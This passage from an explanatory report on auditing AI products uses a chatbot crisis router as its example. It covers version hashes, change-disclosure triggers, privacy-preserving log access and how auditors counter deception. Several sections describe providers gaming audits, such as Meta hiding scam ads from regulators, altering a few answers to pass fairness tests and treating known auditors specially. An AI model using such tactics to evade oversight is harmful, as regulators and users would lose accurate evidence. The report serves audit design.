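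Hashes could solve much of this problem. The company would list the model files, the system prompt, the classifier with its threshold and the routing rules, calculate one hash from the list, and store it with every reply. If the hash on today's replies matches the hash from the test, nothing on the list has changed. The auditor can compare the hashes without seeing the system prompt. During a staged rollout, several hashes would be in use at once, and the auditor could use the logs to find what share of users had each.

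Part of this already exists at Replicate, a hosting company that labels each model version with a hash. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their study. They also note that Together AI, another hosting company, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, while six competitors do not. They take this as evidence that such disclosure is feasible and that the competitors have chosen not to provide it.

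A hash changes when an engineer corrects a typo, so it can't show which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for deciding what a company has to do after a change:

| Trigger | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on capability tests shift past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or the model gains a dangerous new capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
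| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a system prompt, classifier, router, search component, tool, tokenizer or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful one for a feature like the router. The company could undo most of the router's benefit by raising the classifier's threshold, without changing the model, and the drift trigger would miss this if few of its prompts concerned a crisis. The component trigger also avoids disputes over whether a change is large enough to count. But a company that runs thousands of experiments would disclose thousands of changes, so outsiders would need a machine-readable log. Only two of the nine providers offer their current release notes in that form.

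Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative. They also expect companies to tune their products to any fixed set of test prompts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this tuning but not eliminate it.

### What each level of access can establish

Most of these checks need more access than outsiders have today.

| Access | What an auditor could verify about the 40% claim | What would remain unknown |
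|---|---|---|
| Public documents and ordinary use | The wording of the claim, its definitions and any dates | Whether the experiment took place |
| Test accounts | That scripted crises reach the cautious model, and how it replies | How often real users get unsafe replies |
| Aggregate results | The arithmetic, the margin of error and the group sizes | Whether the counts are correct |
| User-level logs and conversations | Assignment, exclusions, labels and the version each user had | Whether the effect lasted after the test ended |
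| Power to order a new holdback group | Whether the current version still has the effect | Effects on users' lives, unless the auditor also surveys them |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) reviewed six ways to audit a platform: reading its code, surveying users, collecting data from its pages, using its data interface, running automated test accounts and recruiting real users to record what they see. Apart from reading the code, these mostly belong in the top two rows of the table. Code shows what engineers were trying to achieve, but outcomes are hard to see in it. The institute says regulators also need documents and interviews with staff. In an interview, an engineer might take five minutes to explain 3,000 missing users, which a statistician could need a week to work out from the logs.

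Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice shows how limited aggregate results are. Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts so that the mix of people who see an advert more closely resembles the mix who were eligible to see it. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes. If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, it equals 0.1. For gender, 91.7% of adverts shown at least 1,000 times must stay within 0.1, so Meta can meet the target even if up to 8.3% of them exceed it.

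The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance. Meta proposed and pays it, with the department's consent. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Guidehouse receives aggregate counts from Meta every four months and recalculates Meta's figures from them. Guidehouse has little means of checking the counts.

Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's new system and one without. The system reduced the demographic differences, but the adverts using it reached fewer people for the same money. Guidehouse had no data on this reduction in reach. The settlement's target is based on how many times an advert appears, so showing it repeatedly to the same people can meet the target. A reviewer could confirm every number Meta supplied without learning that fewer people were seeing adverts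 for homes.

### How auditors could study private conversations

An auditor could answer most questions with user-level logs, but these contain some of the most sensitive text people write. One solution is to keep the data on the company's servers and run the auditor's analysis there.

The non-profit OpenMined built software for this called PySyft. The company loads its data onto a server and gives researchers fake data with the same structure. The researchers use the fake data to write their code, then submit the code to the company, which reviews it, runs it on the real data, and returns only the result.

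The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, tried this in 2023 with LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. The British government case study *OpenMined* reports that four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies. LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, which supplied privacy software for the project. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers found LinkedIn spread its recommendations fairly evenly, while the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos got 75% of recommendations. They also found that Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing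 Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025).

These are real findings about live systems, and Beers and Toner think the same method would work for chatbot logs. But the companies supplied the data and could refuse any question, so a company with an embarrassing experiment could decline to run the code.

Even a total can reveal something about one person, if somebody compares the figures from before and after that person joined. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be datasets that differ by one person, and let *M* be the noisy calculation. For every possible set of results *S*,

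P[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence in the data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals very little about whether they were included.

For a simple count, this level of privacy requires noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly changes the count of 14,910 users who got an unsafe reply with the router. But among 13-year-olds in one country, the true counts might be 20 without the router and 12 with it. The noise could easily hide or reverse that fall, even though it is also 40%. Each question also uses up part of a total privacy allowance, which LinkedIn's staff set in the Christchurch Call project, so an auditor has to decide early which questions matter most.

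*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes platform-supported auditing, which gives the auditor a more active role. The auditor uploads an advert and a list of volunteers whose gender or race is known. The platform uses its algorithm to score the advert's relevance to each volunteer, adds noise and returns the distribution of scores for each group. For the fairness measure studied in the paper, an auditor needs about four times as many volunteers as it would without noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

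Nobody had built this system with a platform when the paper describing it was published. A version for chatbots might let an auditor upload scripted messages and a list of consenting users, then learn how many of those users would be sent to the cautious model. This could show whether the classifier works worse for teenagers or for people who write in a second language.

Even with these methods, the clinicians would still have to read the actual words. They could do so on the company's premises, on screens that don't allow copying, after software has removed names and places, though some people would still be recognisable from their stories. The auditor could also run its own grading model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can certify which code it ran. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an enclave for a different purpose, testing a model without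 revealing the model or the test questions to the other side. The evaluation took less than two hours and showed that the procedure works, but it used an old public model, GPT-2, and public questions. Beers and Toner say that the largest models would require significant further engineering.

### When the company knows who is asking

A correctly conducted audit can still mislead if the company treats the auditor differently from everyone else. Something close to this happened in Japan, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) published. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of adverts to see how many were scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such adverts, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what looked fraudulent. Internal documents describe the aim as making the material "not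 findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually, the staff found no scam adverts for four days in a row.

Meta's spokesman said this was not misleading, because the company also removed the adverts from its platforms. The removals presumably spared some people in Japan a scam, but regulators could no longer use their searches to judge how common scams were among the adverts that nobody had searched for.

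A little special treatment can be enough to pass a test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor who asks a model for 400 decisions, 200 about each of two groups of people, and fails the company if the gap between the groups is too wide. A company that is one percentage point over the limit has to change only two answers to pass. Manipulation can also be unintentional, for example when engineers fix only the prompts that an auditor published last year.

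Auditors can make special treatment harder by using accounts that the company doesn't know about. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that an audit through a single official interface can establish only that the interface complies, so the auditor needs a second, independent source. For the router, testers could send the same crisis messages through the official route and through ordinary-looking accounts, then compare the replies. They should also spread the messages over time, because cheating is easier if the company sees all the questions before answering any (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025)).

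Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding the real questions among many others. The company answers all of them, and cryptography lets the auditor retrieve the answers to the real questions without revealing which questions those are. A dishonest company then has to falsify far more answers, so the auditor is more likely to notice. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400 questions, and the company can't tell which 20, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching a company that falsifies two answers and an 88% chance of catching one that falsifies 40.

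Random samples from old logs have a different advantage, which is that the company gave those replies before anyone could know that an auditor would read them. The company could still edit the logs afterwards, but the auditor could detect this if the company had handed over a hash of each day's records at the time. The auditor can also check whether the logs include the conversations from the unannounced accounts. If a company had left out 5% of all conversations at random, checking for 59 of these would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A company that wanted to deceive would leave out the worst conversations, so the ones the auditor checks for should include some that went badly.

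*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a platform with a large enough model can always game an audit limited to questions and answers, and that regulators therefore need deeper access. Platform-supported auditing also depends on the platform's honesty. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann assume that the platform answers truthfully, partly because of the penalties for cheating, and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Volkswagen's penalties were severe, but they came only after its cars had been detecting emissions tests and cheating on them for years.

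The auditor may also be dishonest, which is a reasonable worry when the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors report repeatedly and that software check each auditor's new results against its own history, so that an honest auditor doesn't look suspicious merely for disagreeing with the others.

Unannounced testing also needs legal protection, because some providers' terms restrict it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest, possibly on the condition that testers are open about their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. The notice should come after the test, or the provider will know which accounts to watch.

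### Cost, speed and the people left without the feature

Reviewing 6,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take clinicians 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. A company with a million flagged users can afford this. A small start-up probably can't, but it also has too few users to run the experiment. Regulators could reserve full audits for the largest companies and for effects that companies advertise, and ask everyone else for the plan, the group sizes and the raw counts, which are easy to provide once a test is over.

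Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object that disclosure raises costs and reduces their freedom to make quick changes. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chatbot's system prompt might change every week, unlike a drug's formula.

Rapid change is the more serious practical problem, because if an audit takes six months, the router may no longer exist when the report comes out. Auditors can speed up much of the work by having software check group sizes and balance every day and having clinicians read a few hundred conversations a month instead of thousands at once. The published claim should also give the version and dates it covers, so readers can see that the 40% applied to the March version and that the company has changed the classifier twice since.

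The hardest objection to a new holdback group is that the auditor would be asking the company to withhold a protection that might work. The number of people affected can be small. If the router cuts the share of users who get an unsafe reply from 5% to 3%, and clinicians read every conversation, about 1,500 people in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. About 30 people in the holdback group would get an unsafe reply that the router would have prevented. If the true fall is only from 4.95% to 4.34%, the holdback group needs about 19,000 people, and about 115 of them would get such a reply.

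Thirty unsafe replies to people in crisis are still a real harm, but that harm has to be weighed against the risk that hundreds of millions of people will rely for years on a protection that does nothing. An auditor can reduce the harm by comparing two versions of the router, so that nobody goes without one, although this shows only which version is better. If the company is already planning to release the feature in stages, it can choose the order at random and use the people still waiting as the control group. An independent committee could watch the results and end the test as soon as the benefit is clear, as in medical trials.

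Some features don't need a holdback. If a platform stops adult strangers from messaging children, an auditor can check that the block works and count the messages that still get through. The platform doesn't need to leave a random group of children unprotected to establish that the block is worthwhile.
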